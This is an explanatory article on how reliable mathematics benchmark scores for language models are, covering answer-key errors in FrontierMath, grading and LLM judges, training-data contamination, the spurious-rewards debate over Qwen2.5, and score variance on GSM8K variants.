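Epoch AI then used AI to help review the whole benchmark. On 11 May, it announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had checked the flags. In version 2, released on 12 June, Epoch AI fixed or dropped 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). It fixed 123 and dropped five in Tiers 1–3 (43% of the problems in those tiers), and fixed 12 and dropped seven in Tier 4 (38%).

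The early reviewers probably missed most of the errors. To be sure of an answer, a reviewer has to solve the problem again, which can take a specialist hours or days. Bad luck in the early sampling can't explain the difference between 5% and 42%. If 42% of problems were faulty, a careful check of 20 would find at most one error only about three times in 10,000. The benchmark grew between the two counts, so they don't cover exactly the same problems.

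### What a faulty key does to a score

Suppose a share $e$ of the key's entries is wrong, and a model's true accuracy is $a$. On a question with a correct entry, the model gets the point with probability $a$. On a question with a faulty entry, it gets the point only if its answer happens to match the mistake. Call the probability of that $m$. If the errors are spread evenly over easy and hard questions,

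$$\text{score} = a(1-e) + me.$$

FrontierMath's answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, so a wrong answer is unlikely to match a wrong entry in the answer key by accident. With $m$ close to zero, the score is about $a(1-e)$. A perfect solver would have scored only 57% on the first version of Tiers 1–3 and 62% on Tier 4.

The formula can be tested on systems with scores on both versions. The last column below is the version 2 score, used as an estimate of $a$, multiplied by $1-e$.

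| System and problem set | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1 score expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tier 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician, Tier 4 | 48% | 75.6% | 46.9% |

The version 1 scores for the two OpenAI models are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The other scores are from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, which took its version 2 figures second-hand from a leaderboard called LM Council. Its figures for Claude Fable 5 agree with those in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which gives 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The newsletter also confirms that all scores rose, but doesn't give one for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's version 1 scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4,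 match Epoch AI's own measurements. The reported rise of GPT-5.5 from 35% to 73% on Tier 4 is therefore credible, though Epoch AI's announcement doesn't confirm it directly.

On Tiers 1–3 the formula comes within about two points of the observed score, so the errors are enough to explain nearly all of GPT-5.5 Pro's rise. The formula also works well for the AI co-mathematician, although that system's first test had no compute limit and so isn't strictly comparable with the others. But the two GPT-5.5 models scored nine or ten points lower on the old Tier 4 than the formula predicts.

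Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems, which limits how much of the rise in scores the corrections can explain. GPT-5.5's scores correspond to 17 correct out of 48 before the corrections and 29 out of 40 after, which suggests that one of the 41 private problems went unscored. The corrections account for this entire gain of 12 only if GPT-5.5 missed all 12 corrected problems before and solved all of them afterwards. GPT-5.5 Pro went from 19 correct to 32, a gain of 13, so it must have solved at least one problem that it had previously missed for some other reason.

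Chance could explain much of this, since each of these scores has a standard error of six or seven points. The settings may have differed between the two tests, or the errors may not have been spread evenly across the problems. A review that relies on AI will most easily find mistakes in problems that AI can solve. If the corrected problems were easier than average for models, the old key lowered their scores by more than the formula predicts.

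Before the audit, these errors looked like a limit on what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of different models and found that they had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once. It then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and every attempt failed. It estimated that the models of the time would solve no more than 70% of the problems, however often it ran them.

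The audit later left between 162 and 172 of those 290 problems unchanged, a range that allows for corrections to the ten public problems. Models had already solved 165, which is very close to that number. If the two groups are mostly the same, models had solved nearly every sound problem by October 2025, and many of the remaining problems had been impossible to get right. The totals alone can't prove this, and outsiders can't check the overlap because the problems are private.

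### Why the ranking survived

Epoch AI reported that the order of the models was similar on both versions. The formula explains this, since it multiplies every model's accuracy by the same $1-e$. An error that marks every model wrong on a question has the same effect on the ranking as deleting the question. The old Tier 4 worked like a test of about 30 problems plus about 18 more that every model failed.

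This makes version 1 a reasonable guide to which model was better, but a less precise one than its size suggested. Version 1 also made the gaps between models look smaller. Two models with true accuracies of 88% and 78% would have scored about 55% and 48%. Statements about the level of ability, such as the claim that the best models failed half of the problems in Tiers 1–3, were wrong. A chart that joins old scores to new ones has a jump in June 2026 that doesn't reflect any improvement in the models.

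Rankings are less reliable when models score close to perfect, as GSM8K shows. In 2025 Joshua Vendrow, Edward Vendrow and colleagues at MIT released GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of its test questions. They ran several leading models and inspected the 219 questions on which at least one model disagreed with the key. They removed 110, mostly for ambiguous wording, corrected the answers to ten, and kept the other 99 unchanged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 405B had each made 45 errors on the original test. On the corrected test, Claude made two and Llama made 17. Nearly all of Claude's supposed errors had been on faulty questions.

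For GSM8K, $m$ can't be ignored. The MIT team removed or corrected 9% of the questions, so if $m$ were 0, no model could have scored above 91%, but both models scored 96.6%. Most of the faulty questions were ambiguous rather than having a wrong answer in the key, and a model still gets the point if it reads an ambiguous question the way its author did.

### Finding the answer and comparing it with the key

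Even when the answer key is correct, the grader has to find the model's final answer and decide whether it matches. A simple grader takes the last number in the text. If a model solves the problem about Ali's and John's schools and ends with "the schools hold 150 students in 3 classes", this grader extracts the 3 and marks the answer wrong. Testers often avoid this by asking the model to put its answer in a marked box, but then a correct answer outside the box can be marked wrong.

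Comparing the two answers as text causes other mistakes, such as treating 1/2 and 0.5, or 1,000 and 1000, as different. Rounding is harder to deal with. If the key has 0.67 and the model answers 2/3, the grader needs some tolerance to accept it. But a tolerance of 1% would also accept 151 students when the correct answer is 150.

Symbolic checkers handle many of these cases by converting both answers into algebraic expressions, subtracting one from the other and trying to simplify the difference to zero. In one competition problem about the height of a cone, the answer key gives $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\sqrt{93}}{6}$ and a model answered $\frac{3+\sqrt{93}}{6}$. The text doesn't match, but the difference is zero because 3/6 is 1/2.

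Some equivalences are much harder to spot. Another competition problem asks for a minimum that depends on $n$. The key gives it as a sum, and GPT-5 simplified the sum to a single term:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\;2i-1) = \left\lceil \frac{n(n+1)}{3} \right\rceil.$$

The brackets on the right mean rounding up to a whole number. If a checker can't simplify the difference between the two expressions, it can substitute numbers and compare the results. For $n=4$ the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 also rounds up to 7. Agreement at many values is strong evidence that two expressions are equal, but not proof. No program can determine equality for every possible pair of expressions, and a checker can't test the model's answer at all if it can't convert it into an expression.

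FrontierMath avoids most extraction problems by requiring a Python object as the answer. That moves the risk to the script that checks the object, which presumably contained the grader error of January 2026.

### When a language model does the grading

Many testers now use a language model as the grader because it can read an answer in almost any form. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, the source of both competition examples above, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The benchmark's creators had supplied a grader called Omni-Judge, a small model they trained to compare answers with the key.

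The team first cleaned the questions. A mathematician read every problem statement twice, looking for missing information and for tasks that can't be graded by comparison with a short answer. The team edited 647 problems, or 14.6%, and tagged 247 as non-standard. The tags mark 61 problems with images, 115 that ask for a proof, 54 that ask for an estimate and 25 that should be deleted. Some problems have more than one tag. The team called the cleaned dataset Omni-MATH-2.

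The tagged problems include cases where a sensible answer was marked wrong. One problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the dataset has no figure. GPT-5's reply was a request for the diagram, which Omni-Judge marked wrong. GPT-5 gave this kind of reply to 28 of the 61 image problems, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of those replies wrong. Another problem awards points based on how close an estimate is. GPT-5's estimate of 143,498 would have earned 18.44 points under the contest's rule, but Omni-Judge gave it no credit because the exact number is 130,348. The proof problems have answer keys such as "Proven", which can't be used to check whether the model's argument is sound.

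Ballon and colleagues then excluded these problems and tested five models on the remaining 4,181. Two graders, Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, scored the same answers.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

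Changing the grader from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first. Gemini had been level with GPT-5 and well behind Kimi K2 Thinking, but with the new grader it led both by at least three points. The two graders' scores for Gemini differed by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12.0 points on the hardest quarter.

Two mathematicians checked which grader was right in 100 of the 338 cases where the graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases they checked, excluding those where the dataset was at fault. Its usual mistake was misjudging whether two answers were equivalent, and it failed even on the cone problem.

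The 96.4% applies only to the answers on which the graders disagreed, which were 8% of GPT-5's answers. The audit can't reveal cases where both graders made the same mistake, and because it covered only GPT-5's answers, it is indirect evidence about Gemini's large gain. GPT-5's two scores differ by only one point because most of the disagreements cancelled out. The 8% disagreement rate and the one-point difference together imply that Omni-Judge rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted nearly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

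Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general relation between grading errors and scores. Let $s$ be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$\text{score} = a\,s + (1-a)\,f.$$

An answer key with errors is the special case in which $s = 1-e$ and $f = 0$. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for two models, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by $s-f$. This makes the measured gap smaller, but the better model stays ahead as long as the grader is better than chance.

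A grader can reverse the ranking of two models if it rejects correct answers from one more often than from the other. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time but often writes its answers in an unusual form, so the grader accepts only 92% of its correct answers. Model B is right 85% of the time, and the grader accepts 99% of its correct answers. If the grader rejects every wrong answer, A scores 82.8% and B scores 84.2%.

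Fiedler found a reversal of this kind with real models. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark, the true accuracies of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B differed by only 0.3 points. When Mistral Large graded the answers, the model with the lower true accuracy appeared to be 4.6 points ahead.

If people check a sample of the grades by hand, they can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve for the true accuracy:

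$$a = \frac{\text{score} - f}{s - f}.$$

Each model needs a separate sample. On the biology questions, Fiedler's estimate of $s-f$ for the same grader was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using one model's rates to correct the other's score can make a comparison less accurate than leaving both scores uncorrected. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 also magnifies any error in the estimates, so it would be better to replace a grader that poor.

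### What an audit can miss

Ballon and colleagues read every question, which can reveal missing diagrams and impossible requests but can miss wrong answers in the key. They didn't set out to check the key, but 14 of the 100 disagreements they examined involved a fault in the dataset. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists four pairs, but GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family. It includes $(9, 2)$, for which $mn-1 = 17$ divides $m^2+n^2 = 85$. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the key and marked the answer wrong, while Omni-Judge accepted it for a bad reason.

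Checking an answer key takes much less work if models answer the questions first and people examine only the cases where the models disagree with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test of this method on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination that covers many subjects. Two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 questions to 12 models from three companies. On 69 questions, the models agreed with each other but not with the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases.

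This method finds only errors that cause models to lose points. If the author of a problem made a tempting mistake and the models make the same one, nobody rechecks the question. Correcting the errors that lower scores while leaving the ones that raise them makes scores rise by more than they should. The method also misses errors in problems that no model can solve, because the models don't agree on a different answer that would raise suspicion. Those errors hold scores down, so the overall bias could go either way.

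The models could also influence the new key. A reviewer who reads a long, confident argument for a different answer may accept it without solving the problem independently. If the argument is wrong, the mistake becomes part of the test and benefits the model that made it and any similar models. Epoch AI's human review protects against this only to the extent that the reviewers work out the answers themselves.

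Auditors can reduce these risks by using models from several companies, hiding the models' answers until a reviewer has solved the problem, and checking a random sample of unflagged problems to estimate how many errors remain. If reviewers solve 100 unflagged problems and find no mistakes, the error rate among the rest is probably below 3%. Checking that many problems takes a few hours for GSM8K, but would take specialists hundreds of hours for FrontierMath.

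## Could the model have seen the test before?

Even when the question, answer key and grader are sound, a model can score the point by remembering the answer. GSM8K, MATH and past AIME papers are on the public internet, often with worked solutions, and companies train language models on much of it. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in the training data. Most companies keep their training data secret, so researchers usually have to infer contamination from how a model behaves.

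### How a test can reach a model

In the simplest case, the training data contains an exact copy of a test question and its answer. A model that has stored both gets the point without being able to solve the problem, like the program described earlier that looks up answers in the key.

Developers try to keep benchmark questions out of training data by deleting text that shares long runs of words with them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what these filters can miss, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the problem and text written by other models. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that reworded copies of benchmark questions were widespread in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, although its developers had worked hard to filter them out. In a controlled experiment, training on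 reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, raised accuracy on MuSR by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. Training on reworded questions from MBPP, a programming test, also raised scores on a different programming test. Near copies can therefore teach a model something general, but a higher score on the copied benchmark doesn't show that this has happened.

Developers can also train a model on problems that resemble the test, much as students practise on old AIME papers. This makes the model better at AIME problems, so its score is a fair measure of that ability but a worse guide to its ability in mathematics generally. Scores rise in a similar way when a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one that does best on the benchmark, even if no version was trained on a test question.

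Finally, a model with web access can look up the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels: search results that reveal the benchmark's name, pages with the source material behind a question, and pages with both the question and its answer. At the last level, the model can copy the answer instead of solving the problem. Looking up a theorem is different, since mathematicians do it all the time. FrontierMath's standard prompt doesn't include a web search tool.

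How much a memorised answer helps depends on what the model could do without it. Suppose a model can solve a share $a$ of the questions unaided and has seen a share $c$ of them in training. Among the questions that it has seen but can't solve, it remembers the answer to a share $r$. If the questions it has seen are as hard as the rest,

$$\text{score} = a + c\,r\,(1-a).$$

If a model has seen the whole test and remembers the answers to a fifth of the problems it would otherwise get wrong, a score of 60% would rise to 68%, but a score of 95% would rise only to 96%. The same exposure therefore helps an average model much more than a strong one.

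### Looking for traces of the questions

One way to detect an exact copy is to give the model the beginning of a question and see whether it can complete it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and with Meta's Llama 3.1. One MATH-500 problem asks for how many integers $n>1$ the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama wrote a different question about divisors.

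The table gives the share of questions that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60% of the text.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, 83 questions | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It could not complete questions from the two newest tests. This pattern is very hard to explain without contamination.

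A low completion rate is much weaker evidence that a model has not seen the test. The model may have seen the questions paraphrased or translated, or seen only the answers. A model can also complete questions it has never seen, because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, even Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 questions.

Other methods use the probability that a model assigns to the text of a question or answer, which tends to be higher for text in its training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detection methods. The researchers trained models on a random half of each benchmark's questions and checked whether the methods could tell that half from the other. Reinforcement learning concealed the contamination. Most leading models undergo reinforcement learning, so when these methods find no contamination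 in one of them, that is weak evidence that it hasn't seen the test.

### Writing a new test to match the old one

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared each model's scores on GSM8K and a new test instead of searching for traces. They commissioned the new test, GSM1k, to resemble GSM8K as closely as possible. A model that remembers GSM8K should therefore do worse on GSM1k, while one that has only learned to do school arithmetic should score about the same on both.

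Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without using language models. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the answers differed. After a further audit, the team chose 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because larger numbers are harder for models.

To check that GSM1k matched GSM8K, the team showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and paid them for finding the odd one out. They found it 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are unlikely to have learned GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

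The most affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and Mistral's family did worse on the new test, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. For a model that scores about 80%, the standard error of the difference between two tests of these sizes is about 1.6 points. A drop of 8 points is therefore much larger than chance would explain, but a drop of 2 or 3 points for a single model could be chance.

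Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models may have done so well because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula above leads to the same conclusion. It also means that GSM1k can't show whether the strongest models had seen GSM8K, only that any exposure made little difference to their scores.

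Models whose scores dropped could still reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

A drop doesn't prove that a model saw the questions. The team measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K and found only a moderate link between that probability and the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train it on individual solution steps, and this training may have taught it GSM8K's methods without exposing it to the questions. By contrast, the Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their published training data contains a few GSM8K questions.

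### Testing on this year's contest

Writing 1,205 matched problems is expensive, but competition organisers already write new problems every year. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, tests models on new contests within hours or days of the questions being published, running each model four times per question. A model that came out before the contest can't have trained on its questions.

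Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, also used the new contests to check the old ones. They compared each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. For example, a model that matched the top 10% of students in 2025 should also have matched the top 10% in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B, another Alibaba model, scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest run by Harvard and MIT students.

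With only 30 questions a year, the difference between one model's two scores can have a standard error of up to 13 points from the choice of questions alone. A 10-point excess for one model is therefore weak evidence that it had seen the test. The same pattern across many models is stronger evidence, but the models all answered the same questions, so they don't count as independent cases. If AIME 2024 happened to suit language models better than it suited students, every model would look contaminated. The HMMT result makes this less likely, and a 40-point excess is too large to be explained by either chance in the choice of questions or a test that suited models better.

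New contests can include problems similar to ones already online. The team used a web research tool and found such matches for eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. Most of these problems were easy, and the team concluded that they didn't affect the overall results.

A more important limitation is that this protection covers only models released before the contest. GPT-5 had the highest average in MathArena's 2025 results, with 91.3% over four contests, but OpenAI released it in August, after all four had taken place. MathArena marks such cases on its leaderboard, but people who copy only the score leave out the warning.

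### Defining contamination by its effect

*ConStat* (2024) treats contamination as a matter of performance. Under its definition, a model is contaminated if its benchmark score is higher than its results on comparable tests would predict, however that came about. The method uses other models to learn how scores on a reference test usually translate into scores on the benchmark, and then calculates

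$$\text{excess} = \text{benchmark score} - \text{score predicted from the reference test}.$$

A statistical test then shows whether the excess is larger than chance would explain. What the excess means depends on the reference test. If a model does worse on reworded versions of the same questions, its score depends on their wording. If it does worse on new questions of the same kind, as in GSM1k, it has learned those particular questions. If it does worse only on a different benchmark for the same skill, its training may have suited one benchmark's style. The method flagged very high contamination in Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-34B, and high contamination in Llama-3-70B.

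This approach measures how far a leaderboard reader should discount a score, and it needs no access to training data. But the accuracy of its prediction depends on the models used to make it. If most of them have also seen the benchmark, an inflated score looks normal. A model can also score higher than predicted without having seen the benchmark, for instance if it is good at algebra and the reference test has more geometry than the benchmark.

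### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

The most disputed case of contamination in mathematics began with an experiment on training. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes a group of answers to each question and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, normally 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common method called GRPO converts the rewards into

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

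and makes answers with positive $A_i$ more probable and those with negative $A_i$ less probable.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with useless ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, rewards for matching a wrong label by 24.1, and coin-toss rewards by 21.4. With coin tosses, the average $A_i$ is zero for right and wrong answers alike, so the rewards can't have taught the model any mathematics. The useless rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse.

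Shao and colleagues attributed much of the gain to Qwen's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before the training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it could not run any, and those answers were more often correct. The training raised the share to over 90%. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points.

They think the random rewards strengthened this habit through clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise only to 60%. For a token at 85%, the limit would be 102%, so clipping never stops it from rising. Clipping therefore limits changes to less probable tokens more than changes to those the model already favours.

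Wu and colleagues, who ran the completion test, argue that the answer the model already favoured was the memorised one. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers destroyed performance. The AIME results of Shao and colleagues fit this account. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model's training data, useless rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

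However, the clean test also sets a different kind of task from MATH-500. It consists of long calculations with decimal answers, and its rewards depend on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. Random rewards might fail there because of these differences.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu offered a more mundane explanation, that training may have done little more than teach the model the answer format. They examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that in most of them the starting models scored well below what Alibaba or independent testers had obtained with suitable prompts and settings. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the starting score of Qwen's base models, and that much of the apparent gain only made up for this.

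Later work has supported both sides. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen runs and that accuracy often improved without it. They also trained a Llama model, which had already been trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions, with random rewards. Its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training collapsed. They conclude that strong models benefit because more of their randomly rewarded answers are correct. But more of their unrewarded answers are correct too, so this might explain why random rewards do less harm to strong models, but it is a weaker explanation for a gain. They also report that the Llama model's base and teacher had both shown contamination on MATH-500, so the experiment doesn't rule out memory as the cause.

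In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internal workings. Training with useless rewards made the MATH-500 answers more predictable to Qwen but the full text less predictable, while both became less predictable to Llama. The team could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting particular neurons. This is good evidence that Qwen was retrieving something. But the team classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. They also treated the MinervaMath benchmark as contaminated, though in the completion test Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60%.

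*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the contamination account. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its development and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems, for which the model had no stored answers to recall. Late versions could still improve when trained with random rewards. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

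Those are the best runs, and a developer needs correct answers to know which run is best. Average gains were smaller. In a related experiment with 16 runs, a model that started at 13.5% gained 13.7 points on average, and the best run reached 57%. Leaked answers still can't produce an average gain of that size on fresh problems, so random rewards can work without contamination.

*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, treats the cause of the gains as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Even so, the completion test makes it almost certain that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500. Whatever the cause, if rewards assigned by coin toss can add 21 points, a gain of that size from a new training method doesn't show that the method taught the model mathematics. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains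 "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Who can see FrontierMath?

Keeping the questions private should prevent all of this, as long as the model's developer can't see them. FrontierMath doesn't fully meet that condition. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for all but 50. For those 50, a holdout set, the agreement gives OpenAI the statements but not the solutions. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions.

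Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and asked for it before announcing the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI gave permission only shortly before announcing o3 and the model's 25% score in December. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership but didn't explain the terms of ownership and access until later. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have told them more, and promised to disclose sponsorship and access before people contribute to future work.

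None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and there are two reasons to doubt that memorised answers explain the high scores. First, Anthropic doesn't share OpenAI's access, yet its Claude Fable 5 also scored nearly 90%. Second, a model that recited the faulty answer key would have scored well on version 1 and lost points when Epoch AI corrected the key. Instead, GPT-5.5 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 rose by 35 points, about what the formula in the previous section gives for a model that solved the problems and almost never reproduced the key's mistakes.

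This argument counts against wholesale memorisation but not against subtler advantages. A company that has the problems can train its model on similar ones, adjust its tools to suit them or choose the model version that scores best on them. Any of these could add a few points, which matters when OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on Tier 4 is four problems.

The holdout set allows a direct check, because Epoch AI can compare an OpenAI model's accuracy on those 50 problems with its accuracy on the rest. But for a model scoring near 50%, the difference in accuracy between 50 problems and 250 has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so an advantage of less than about 15 points could be due to chance. OpenAI also has the statements of the holdout problems, and its staff or models could work out the answers. The cleanest comparison would use problems that no developer has seen in any form.

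### What each defence costs

Private tests are the least open. Nobody outside could have found most of FrontierMath's errors, and other researchers can't repeat Epoch AI's measurements. Writing the questions is also expensive. Balunovic and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam, another hard benchmark, needed a prize pool of $500,000. But a private test gives every model the same questions for years, so scores remain comparable. The questions also become less secret with use, because a tester has to send them to a company's servers to test its model. Zhang and colleagues kept some finished GSM1k problems in reserve for this reason.

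Anyone can use fresh contests, and testing models on them is cheap. MathArena's experiments on more than 50 models cost about $2,000 in fees to model providers, though grading proofs also takes expert time. But scores are hard to compare, because the questions change every year, each contest is small, and a model released in March may have trained on February's questions, unlike one released in January. Suitable contests are also running out, as leading models already solve nearly every problem on those with short answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena's move to AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, and calls final-answer contests only one component of the platform.

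Once someone has written a program to generate questions, producing more takes almost no effort, and anyone can inspect the program. A tester can give each model a new set at the same level of difficulty. However, generated questions cover a narrow range of mathematics. Testers learn little about a model's geometry from random arithmetic problems, and changing the numbers in a known problem doesn't change the method for solving it, so a model that has learned the method keeps its advantage.

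Combining approaches is practical for most published scores. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025, which gave them a clean test first and public scrutiny afterwards. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends reporting a control benchmark from the same field beside the main one. A developer who reports AIME 2024 could, for example, also report the first AIME held after the model's training data ended, which would add 30 questions.

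## Do scores fall when only the names and numbers change?

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on GSM8K questions with new names and numbers and reported that most did worse than on the originals. They concluded that language models don't really reason. Later work has explained away much of the drop, but not all of it.

### From one question to fifty

One GSM8K question describes a toy collection with 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. To turn this question into a template, the team gave each number a range and required the parts to add up to the total. A program then drew new values. In one variant, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total, so the tube held 90 balls.

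Other templates need different conditions, such as divisibility, to keep the answer a whole number. The team read ten variants of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

They arranged the 5,000 variants into 50 sets, each with one variant of each of the 100 questions. They then tested 25 models, from small open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Scores varied between sets, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 22 scored higher on the original questions than they did on average across the 50 sets.

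Changing only the names affected scores fairly little, while changing the numbers lowered them further and made them vary more. Mirzadeh and colleagues still found it striking that scores varied at all when only the names changed, because they wouldn't expect this of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. They suggest that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

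### How far apart should fifty scores be?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an article on the blog of a machine learning conference. They pointed out that 50 scores on sets of 100 questions would vary a good deal even if nothing interesting was going on. If a model has an 80% chance on every question, the standard deviation of its score on one set is

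$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04,$$

or 4 points. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a bell curve are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which here is 18 points. The reported gaps of 12 to 15 points are smaller than that.

The measured standard deviations are smaller because 4 points is an upper limit. The calculation treats all questions as equally hard, but every set uses the same 100 templates, and a template that the model always solves adds nothing to the variation. Phi-3.5-mini's measured standard deviation was 3.4 points. Multiplying this by 4.5 gives a gap of 15 points, which is what the team observed.

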